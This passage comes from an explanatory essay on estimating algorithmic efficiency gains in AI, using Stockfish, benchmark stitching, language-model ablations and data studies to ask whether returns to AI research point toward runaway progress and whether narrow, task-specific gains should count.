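$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and slows if r is below 1.

For chess, Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted a gain of ΔE Elo into an efficiency factor of exp(ΔE/143), so a gain of 99 Elo counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the computer network the project uses to test proposed changes. Their best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, giving r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. At that value of r, doubling the cumulative research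 input would make the engine about 1.8 times as efficient.

For four other fields, the only data were an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers. The estimate for each field started from a very broad prior distribution, which was updated on that single rate.

| Field | Research input | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Fishtest tests per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
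| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 (90% interval 0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solving | Authors of papers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess the most weight because it had the best data. It calls the result "some weak evidence" against runaway progress if AI research resembles research on chess engines.

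The frequent measurements changed the estimate of r considerably. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) would have given r = 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. More testing was also associated with faster progress (p = 0.004), although the progress might have led to the testing, if volunteers run more tests when the project is going well.

However, the estimate depends on how many Elo points a doubling of compute adds. If it adds fewer, the same rise in Elo represents more doublings of efficiency, and r rises in proportion. At 70 Elo per doubling, a figure from the forum discussion, r would be 0.825 × 99/70, or about 1.17. The higher value of 99 may suit Stockfish's tests better, because extra speed adds more Elo in fast games. But even within chess, a reasonable disagreement about this constant is enough to move r across the threshold.

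### From chess to AI research

Applying r = 0.83 to AI research assumes that the two kinds of research respond similarly to extra effort, and there are reasons to doubt this.

Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting tests, which take mostly computer time. In the runaway scenario, better AI supplies more researchers on the same computers. Stockfish development would lack this feedback loop even if r were 2, because test games have fixed time limits, so a stronger engine doesn't let the project run more of them.

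More AI researchers might also have to share a fixed amount of compute for their experiments. Suppose research input depends on labour L and experimental compute K in the form

$$I = K^{\varepsilon} L^{1-\varepsilon}$$

If only L grows with AI efficiency, acceleration requires (1 − ε)r > 1. With ε = 2/3, r would have to exceed 3. The chess estimate and the median for reinforcement learning would both fall far short of that. Epoch AI also points out that software and hardware have historically improved together, so software might advance more slowly without new hardware.

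Chess also has a natural limit in perfect play. As engines approach it, more of their games end in draws, and Silver and colleagues note that this compresses the Elo scale. Returns in Stockfish may therefore have diminished partly because the engine had little room left to improve. AI researchers can move to harder tasks, so chess may understate the returns to their work.

Chess suits the question better than the other fields in one respect. Stockfish's A measures how efficiently the program runs, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of computers could support. The vision data measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much practice a program needs. But the standard error of 0.15 covers only the fit to Stockfish's history, not the differences between chess and AI, which are probably the larger source of uncertainty.

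### Research that came from other fields

Stockfish's largest jump came from NNUE, a type of neural network first developed for shogi. It added 93 Elo in its first test, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.9 under Erdil and colleagues' conversion. Fishtest recorded the tests of the new network, but not the shogi research behind it or the computation that produced Leela's games, on which later Stockfish networks were trained. Erdil and colleagues fitted a model that allows for sudden jumps separate from ordinary progress, but it has no term for this unrecorded research and computation.

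Economists call such benefits from other people's research "spillovers." Erdil and colleagues discuss how hard it is to decide whose work should count. For chess engines, one could count only the people working on the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs.

The effect on r depends on how fast the omitted research grew, not on how large it was. Suppose a field's efficiency doubles six times while its own research input doubles four times, so r = 6/4 = 1.5. If the total useful research across all fields doubles only three times, the corrected r is 2. If it doubles eight times, the corrected r is 0.75. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, narrow measures of input often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a low base. In that case, including the omitted research raises r.

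Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty. The estimate for this field uses Florian Dorner's finding that sample efficiency doubled about every 11 months between 2015 and 2019, meaning that the practice needed to reach a given score halved over each such period. Dorner's data came from Atari games and simulated control tasks. The research input was the number of authors whose papers a database had labelled as reinforcement learning. That count leaves out researchers who improved image-recognition networks or general training methods, although programs that learn from a screen use both. Adding every author in computer vision would overcount, since most of their work has no bearing on Atari. It isn't clear whether a proper correction would raise or lower the estimate.

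Better sample efficiency can also cost compute, as with DreamerV3's replay ratio, so the reinforcement-learning estimate of r concerns a different quantity from G.

Spillovers also prevented some earlier research on other technologies. Erdil and colleagues quote economists who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and the economists couldn't construct a measure of all the relevant research.

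Spillovers also distort the measurement of output. When an idea from games helps elsewhere, as learned search helped with sorting and formal proof, no measure of game strength captures the benefit. An estimate based on one game can therefore omit this benefit while counting other people's ideas as the work of that game's researchers, and neither error is visible in the game's ratings.

### Many benchmarks at once

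*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids reliance on any one task. Its researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models, almost all of them language models, on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model m has a single capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α_b controls how steeply benchmark scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts this "benchmark stitching" among recent techniques with great empirical success, but warns that many benchmarks are rapidly becoming too easy.

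To get from capability to efficiency, the researchers related it to training compute F:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + q_m$$

Here q is the quality of the model's algorithms and k is how much capability rises with compute. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, within each of which the training method was the same and only the scale differed. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

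$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year. The range was very wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because the Llama families gave different values of k. The Llama 2 family implied a yearly gain of 4, and Llama 3.1 implied 20.

This estimate does not include specialised game programs. The researchers dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and a chess engine has no scores on any of them. Games appear only as tests for general models, which play a set of games in Balrog and build factories in the video game Factorio in another benchmark. The researchers also left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many agents built specifically for a software-repair test, because their estimated capability could be misleadingly high.

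If a narrow improvement gets in anyway, the design dilutes it. Suppose a model has taken ten benchmarks that all carry equal weight and are neither too easy nor too hard for it. A new method gives the twelvefold gain from the earlier example on one benchmark and none on the other nine. The fitted capability rises by about a tenth of what it would if the method helped everywhere, so the estimated gain is

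$$12^{1/10} \approx 1.3$$

This is the weighted geometric average from earlier, with a weight of one tenth for each benchmark. The rest of the improvement appears as a residual, the difference between the model's actual score and the score that its overall capability predicts. The study found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software-repair test. On GeoBench, a test of working out where pictures were taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

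Dilution depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. If five of the ten tested programming, a method that gave a twelvefold gain in programming and nothing elsewhere would count as an overall gain of √12, or about 3.5. According to the study, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, and the benchmarks used are probably biased toward mathematics and reasoning. The method therefore gives almost no weight to an advance confined to one game, but it can count much of an advance confined to mathematics or programming as general progress.

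## The same problem in language models

Methods for training language models can also be narrow. Some save far more compute in large models than in small ones. Others help only on a particular hardware setup, or raise scores mainly on the tests their developers had in mind. The measured gains are real, but they may not hold under other conditions.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions caused the drop. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss.

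| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input to each block instead of its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Below 1.05 |

Multiplying these factors overstated the joint effect of the changes. When the researchers reversed four design choices at once, the separate factors multiplied to a predicted gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33 from fitted curves, or 2.7 from individual training runs. Wu suspected the opposite for KataGo, that multiplying the ablation factors understated their joint effect.

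Even after adding published estimates for better data and other methods they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 at this small scale. They therefore tested whether the gains depend on scale. They trained transformers of many sizes and compared them with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They fitted each type's results with

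$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the loss of transformers falls faster as compute grows. If the old method has exponent a and the new one b, setting their losses equal gives

$$g(m, d, s) \propto s^{\,1 - a/b}$$

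With the fitted exponents, the gain from switching to transformers grows by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in s, the compute an LSTM would need.

Suppose a new architecture has a gain of 2 at s = 10¹⁸, and the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in s.

| Compute needed with the old architecture, s | Compute needed with the new one | g(m, d, s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
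| 10²⁰ | 1.25 × 10¹⁹ | 8 |
| 10²² | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 32 |
| 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 128 |

A developer who adopts the new architecture at the start and then trains larger models, raising s tenfold a year, moves from the top row to the bottom in six years. Efficiency doubles every year relative to the old architecture but does not improve relative to the new one, because nobody has invented anything since the start. A developer who stays at the smallest scale has a gain of 2 throughout.

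In projections by Gundlach and colleagues, the rate of progress also depends on the reference method. They considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Efficiency grew by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to ordinary transformers, which use all of their parameters. They got 0% because they assumed that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² operations, and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. If either is right, the growth rate relative to ordinary transformers is also above zero.

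The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identified was a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. A rule from 2020 put most additional compute into the model, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases model size and data roughly equally. They calculated this gain from a formula, assuming that developers had followed both rules. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their level for 2023, the reconstruction is

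$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

where 352 comes from the move to transformers, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 from everything else they included. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total on a log scale. The 88% is thus a share of the reconstructed 3,360, not of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Measured against 22,000, the share would be about 72%, and a factor of 6.5 would remain unexplained. The reconstruction leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens.

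The total is also sensitive to the exponents. Changing the gap between them by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total. Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, and that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that appear only as compute grows.

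Scale dependence distorts an estimate more when compute grew more between the two methods being compared. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, a gain of 3.3. If the company instead runs its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵, the old methods need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5. The figure of 3.3 is therefore somewhat too high for a forecast in which compute stays fixed, but far less so than a figure measured against LSTMs.

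### Gains tied to one setup

Engineers can make training faster without reducing the number of operations. They can store numbers in fewer bits, divide the work better among chips, or rearrange memory so that the chips wait less. These changes don't affect gains measured in operations, but they do reduce the chip-hours or dollars needed for training.

A forum post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, treats many of these "optimizations" as specific to one combination of hardware and model. The post guesses that they could make a hasty first implementation 20 times faster, but would speed up one that engineers had already worked on for many months by perhaps a factor of three. These gains are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit, so a 20-fold gain in two years doesn't imply a 400-fold gain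 in four. When the hardware changes, engineers have to do much of the work again.

This can lead forecasters to count the same progress twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and the chips drop from 60% to 40% of their peak speed because they spend more time communicating. Engineers then bring them back to 60%, so the company can do twice as many operations as it could with the original chips. A forecaster who records both a doubling of compute and a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain from the engineers' fix will estimate a threefold improvement.

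The post also divides up the difference in cost between GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, and nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. The author suggests

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, optimisations and better data. These factors are guesses that fit the total, not measurements. They show how a 600-fold drop in cost could contain only a fivefold gain from learning algorithms. The post puts all such gains since 2018, beyond the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, at probably less than tenfold. A commenter, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, replied with a long list of methods from DeepSeek-V3 and other leading open models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as training a model to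 predict several tokens at once. The post's tenfold figure already includes a guessed factor of two for methods that the study left out, and the list doesn't show whether that is enough.

The NanoGPT speedrun contest gives more direct evidence about gains from small experiments. Contestants try to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. According to *Aster* (2026), a paper on an AI system of the same name, the record fell from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds, about a 28-fold speedup.

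*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the changes behind the early records, which brought the time down to 7.8 minutes. Three depended mainly on the computing setup: spreading the optimiser's work across processors, upgrading a software library and using a shorter number format. Together, these three contributed about 16% of the improvement on a log scale. The rest came from the model's design, the optimiser and tuning. Some later records relied much more on the setup. Aster, for example, cut the last 1.6 seconds by refining low-level code for the graphics processors.

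Many of the methods carried over to a model roughly three times as large. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes most of the improvement in a second contest, for this medium-sized model, to methods from the small-model contest. The medium-sized model is still far smaller than leading models, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* predicts that only some of the recent improvements will work at larger scales.

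The speedrun's best-known product is Muon, an optimiser (the rule for changing a network's weights after each batch of examples). The standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights together as a matrix. The Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2, so the method has been useful beyond the contest. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested how much compute such optimisers save on models of four sizes. It found that the best matrix-based optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. It did not test models as large as Kimi K2, where the advantage might be smaller still or might level off.

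Many published comparisons had also used a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only its learning rate in one widely copied recipe made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as had been claimed for many new optimisers.

Even the ranking of optimisers can depend on the hardware. Another group found that two improved versions of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues trace the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each change to its weights. The other group seems to have used one to eight graphics processors, which work well with small batches, while Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's chips, which need larger ones. Small batches give noisier information about how to change the weights, and the two AdamW versions are good at averaging out noise. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) adds that dividing a model among many machines changes the resources needed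 to store and share an optimiser's data, and recommends testing optimisers at several scales.

### Data chosen for the tests

Developers can also improve a score by choosing training text that resembles the test. A training run can use only a limited amount of text, so adding pages that help with school science questions means leaving out others, perhaps legal opinions or computer code. The model then needs less compute to reach a given score on science questions, but it may need more to do as well as before on the subjects left out.

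Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much improvements in data had helped small models. They trained models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, taking one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training text differed, they could not compare the models by their loss on it, so they used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model design a gain of 3.7.

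Multiplying these factors gives 44, but Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.57 a year from using both improvements together, which comes to only about 15 over six years. The share due to data therefore depends on the order in which one adds the improvements. If data comes first, it contributes a factor of 12 out of the 15, or 92% on a log scale. If model design comes first, data contributes the remaining factor of about 4, or 52%. Data accounts for at least half of the gain in either order.

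The results also depend on the tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the 2019 collection of web pages. Patel and Han suggest that much of its specialised text helped little on the tests, which use ordinary English prose. They expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers. The 12-fold gain is thus not a gain for language models in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a similar finding by Saada and colleagues from 2025, that selecting text with a quality classifier can raise benchmark scores without reducing loss even on high-quality text.

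Data methods can also lose their value with scale. Mohri and colleagues took 670 million tokens of web text, filtered them in five ways and trained models of various sizes on each version. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but the best with enough compute and a large enough model, because larger models could learn something useful even from poor text. For one well-known filter, g therefore falls below 1 at a large enough scale. But the researchers project that, for a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, this could start at about 10³⁰ operations, far more than developers use today, so the filter may keep saving compute for a long time.

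Epoch AI argues that better data may explain much of the rapid progress researchers have attributed to algorithms. Its essay draws on Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which criticises the use of "algorithmic progress" for all progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train models on largely unprocessed web pages. They now use filtered and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at particular tasks, and spend billions of dollars on data. Epoch AI doubts that data explains all of the progress, because some estimates that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress.

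Data produced by another model can make a gain look especially large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities while using 3% of the compute, a gain of more than 30-fold if the compute used to train BERT is ignored. If BERT's training produced only this one smaller model, the total compute was 103% of the original, and there was no saving. Developers save compute only if they also use BERT for other purposes or train many small models from it. Stockfish's use of Leela's data raised the same problem.

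Models have improved on many different tests at once, which is the main reply to the charge that they are tuned to benchmarks. Training text chosen for a geography quiz should not help with programming. An improvement on only one benchmark also has little effect on an estimate that combines dozens. Epoch AI thinks tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent.

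Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also reports that the length of task an AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing faster in 2024. This is a good argument against the idea that progress comes from tuning models to a few tests, because tuning them only to the index's benchmarks would have been less likely to improve their results on METR's tasks.

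The argument is weaker if the tests have a lot in common, as Atari games do, or if most of them cover mathematics and programming. A company with enough money could also collect data for each popular benchmark separately, and the combined score would rise just as it would after a general improvement.

### Two measures at Anthropic

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of progress, measured by both pretraining loss and a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The index also captures later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions.

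The two measures can give considerably different results. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company, because Anthropic and OpenAI measured them on different text.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
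| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The two Claude models have the same loss, but the later one is clearly more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower index score, because o3 received much more reinforcement learning. An efficiency estimate based on loss would miss these improvements. It may also miss much of the benefit of better data, which *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests may improve performance on practical tasks much more than it improves loss.

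According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is strong evidence that methods improved, because capabilities rose so much without larger training runs. But the news report gives no efficiency factor. Calculating G would require the amount of compute used for each model and the amount older methods would have needed to match it, and an upper limit of 10²⁶ operations gives neither. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments and synthetic data, so the figure for a training run may omit some of the compute that improved the model.

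Progress in loss also doesn't convert into progress in capability at a fixed rate. The same report cites METR's finding that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, but growth in its models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index had not sped up as much.

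## Whether narrow gains should count

A method that saves compute on only one game, test or type of chip is a real gain, but researchers disagree about whether to count it in estimates of general AI efficiency. Some would exclude it because it is weak evidence about efficiency on other tasks. Others reply that estimates are already too low, or that narrow work is how new methods become efficient enough to use. A compromise is to weight each gain by how much of AI it covers.

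### Two ways to gain on one task

Barnett (2023) makes the most direct argument for excluding narrow gains, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. The essay's forecast of when AI will be able to automate most work depends partly on the rate of algorithmic progress. Much of the evidence on that rate came from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet halved about every nine months.

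Barnett points out that researchers can become more efficient on ImageNet by inventing better general-purpose learning algorithms or by developing methods that work only on ImageNet. The measured rate of progress includes both, but only the general-purpose algorithms help to automate other work. A rate measured on any single narrow task should therefore overstate general progress.

This conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that general methods help the measured task at least as much as the average task. Suppose general methods give a 3-fold gain on the measured task and a 10-fold gain on average elsewhere, while narrow methods add a factor of 2 on the measured task. The measured gain is then 6-fold, which still underestimates the average gain from general methods. Something like this may have happened with image recognition, which improved more slowly than translation in Hernandez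 and Brown's data. The gain in translation came from the transformer, which has proved useful far beyond translation.

However, there is reason to expect larger gains on measured tasks than on others. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that all their measurements came from tasks with heavy investment and widely recognised progress. Researchers compete on such tasks, so they develop narrow methods for them and favour general methods that happen to work well on them. The bias Barnett describes is probably real, but its size depends on the task.

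A commenter on the essay raised a harder case, mixed-integer programming, which companies use for problems such as scheduling. Hernandez and Brown report a 500,000-fold speedup over about 20 years on a collection of 1,892 such problems from universities and industry. The commenter suspected that most of the improvements exploit the structure of special classes of problems, and asked whether that is general progress. Each improvement may be narrow, but if together they cover most of the problems companies have, the combined gain is broad, and a forecaster who excluded the improvements one by one would miss it.

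### Skill that knowledge or practice can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that high skill at one task, such as a game, is poor evidence of general ability, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A developer can raise a program's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the program more practice, and neither necessarily makes the program better at learning anything else.

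Two extreme cases illustrate the argument. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is Chollet's example of a system made entirely of built-in knowledge. Its builders learned how to make a chess program, but neither the program nor what they learned was useful beyond similar board games. The opposite extreme is a program that stores situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game. But its rule for judging similarity never changes, so more data would never make it better at generalising.

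An efficiency estimate already accounts for practice, because practice takes compute. The lookup program would need so much practice that it would do very badly. Built-in knowledge, however, reduces the compute needed for training, and nobody counts the work of acquiring it. Chollet's argument therefore applies fully to built-in knowledge, but it applies to practice only when developers use practice data they didn't spend compute to generate, as Stockfish's developers did with Leela's data.

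Chollet also wrote in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had no known applications outside board games. Researchers have since adapted AlphaZero's approach to matrix multiplication, sorting and formal proof. The trained Go network is still useless for all three, as the argument about skill implies. But a forecaster who called the method narrow in 2019 because nobody had used it elsewhere would have been wrong.

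Recent tests show how large an effect built-in knowledge can have. Chollet's ARC is a series of puzzles meant to measure how well a system learns something new, and its third version consists of small interactive games. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness, which is software that organises the model's input and strategy. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

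Gains from practice on a test are harder to separate from gains in general ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that a language model, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, correctly used ARC's colours for the numbers, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC puzzles were probably well represented in its training data. The report calls this "knowledge overfitting" but also says that reasoning systems have made genuine progress and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. A model can benefit from both overfitting and genuine progress, so its score doesn't show how much of the gain to exclude.

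Excluding all built-in knowledge isn't an option either. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that people may also have built-in structure, for example for learning language, and that nobody should expect a system without it to learn as quickly. The practical problem is deciding which built-in knowledge is general enough to allow. Chollet would allow roughly what humans are born with, such as a basic understanding of objects. That makes sense for comparing machines with people, but an engineer can't use it to class a network design that suits both photographs and Go boards.

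*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions Chollet's definition by asking whether intelligence is nothing more than efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Efficiency estimates don't need to settle this question, because Chollet accepts that performance on one task is the right measure for someone whose goal is that task. His argument excludes narrow gains as evidence of general ability, but some estimates can still count them.

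### Does built-in knowledge get overtaken?

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a historical reason to disregard narrow methods, which is that they don't last. The argument makes four claims about AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress from it levels off, and the knowledge can even hold back further progress.
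4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

The underlying cause is the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to work as if their compute will stay the same, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. Within a few years they have far more compute, and a method that makes good use of it does better. In the earlier notation, the gain g from built-in knowledge falls towards 1, or below it, as the scale s grows.

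Sutton's first example is Deep Blue's 1997 victory, which he attributes to deep search. The win dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. Chollet uses the same program as an example of pure built-in knowledge. Both descriptions have some basis, because Deep Blue combined a search method that works in many games with scoring rules that work only in chess. The match result can't show how much each part contributed, so it is weaker evidence for either argument than it looks.

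AlphaGo Zero's success supports the claim that search and learning bring breakthroughs, since it surpassed Go programs that had human games and handcrafted inputs. It is less clear that built-in knowledge then became useless. Wu concluded from KataGo's ablations that AlphaZero could succeed without game-specific inputs but was "far from obsoleting them". KataGo's developers kept such inputs as they used more compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and lists hand-engineered features among its components. Its latest networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, about 29 times the 513 days for the version that beat ELF OpenGo. Nobody has published an ablation at that scale, so the features may have stopped helping, but they had not prevented KataGo from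 becoming the strongest publicly available program.

The shorter ablations only partly fit Sutton's pattern. Three of the general methods (global pooling, forced playouts with target pruning, and predicting the opponent's reply) helped little at first and more later, and Wu suspected that their value would keep growing. But the ownership and score targets, which contain knowledge of Go, were still helping at the end of the two-day runs, when KataGo played at about the level of a human professional.

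In chess, a learned evaluation replaced the handwritten one, as Sutton would predict, but Stockfish still depends on a network design that suits only a small family of games. Poker programs stopped needing handmade card groups but still limited the bet sizes they considered. Sutton likewise allows that modern image-recognition networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which are built-in knowledge about images.

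The games support a narrower version of the argument. Learning has mostly replaced human judgements, such as how many points to deduct for an exposed king. Knowledge about the structure of a problem has lasted longer, as have facts that a computer can work out exactly from the rules, such as the liberties of a group of stones. A forecaster can reasonably expect the gain from handwritten judgements to disappear, but has less reason to expect the same of every game-specific method.

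Where built-in knowledge does disappear, it also disappears from comparisons over long periods. Suppose a program in 2010 uses a narrow trick worth a factor of 3, and a program in 2020 reaches the same strength without the trick and with a twentieth of the compute. If the factors multiply, the general gain is 60, because general methods also had to make up for the lost trick:

$$G_{\text{task}} = 60 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 20$$

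The measured gain of 20 therefore understates general progress. A comparison over one or two years is more likely to include new tricks that nobody has replaced yet. If Sutton is right, forecasters extending a short trend should worry more about narrow methods than those extending a long one.

### The cost of reaching a level for the first time

Hernandez and Brown argue that a record of reductions in the compute needed for training leaves out the breakthrough that first made a level of performance reachable. They think these missing gains, perhaps 100-fold or more, bias an estimate downwards by more than narrow methods bias it upwards.

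A rough calculation shows that the argument holds even if only part of the missing gain was general. Suppose that half of Hernandez and Brown's 25-fold gain in image recognition, on a log scale, came from narrow methods. The general gain is then 5-fold, so the record overstates it by a factor of 5. Suppose also that the record omits a 100-fold gain from a breakthrough. The two errors cancel if 35% of that gain, on a log scale, was general, because 100 to the power 0.35 is about 5. If the share was larger, the recorded figure is an underestimate. If the missing gain is 1,000-fold, as Hernandez and Brown suggest for Go, a share of about 23% is enough.

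The weak point is that nobody has measured the missing gains or what share of them came from general-purpose methods. The first program to reach a new level can rely on a lot of narrow game knowledge. The original AlphaGo learned from expert games and used handcrafted inputs, so some of the compute it saved over a scaled-up DQN came from knowledge specific to Go.

The missing gains also depend on which method is used for comparison. Hernandez and Brown observe that going back far enough means comparing modern programs with brute-force search, which makes the gain astronomically large. In such cases, they advise looking at the whole curve of performance against compute, since a single factor may mean little. They also suggest extending an older method's curve to estimate how much compute it would have needed to reach the new level. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did this for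 language models, and its total was very sensitive to the fitted exponents.

A forecaster who wants a yearly rate also has to know how often breakthroughs happen. A 25-fold gain over six years is a factor of 1.7 a year. If fully general 100-fold breakthroughs happened once a decade, they would multiply that rate by 1.6, raising it to 2.7. If they happened once every 30 years, the rate would rise only to 2.0.

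Given these uncertainties, Hernandez and Brown have a good case that the historical record understates how much algorithms have contributed to AI, but that is not a good reason to leave narrow gains in the estimate to compensate. The size of a narrow gain in Go has no fixed relation to the size of a missing breakthrough in image recognition, so the two errors would cancel only by luck. A forecaster does better to estimate and report each error separately.

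### Making a feasible task cheap

The commenter on Barnett's essay agreed that single-task rates overstate general progress but suggested that narrow work also contributes to automation. Typically, a general method makes a problem solvable, and people who focus on that problem then make the solution cheap enough to use.

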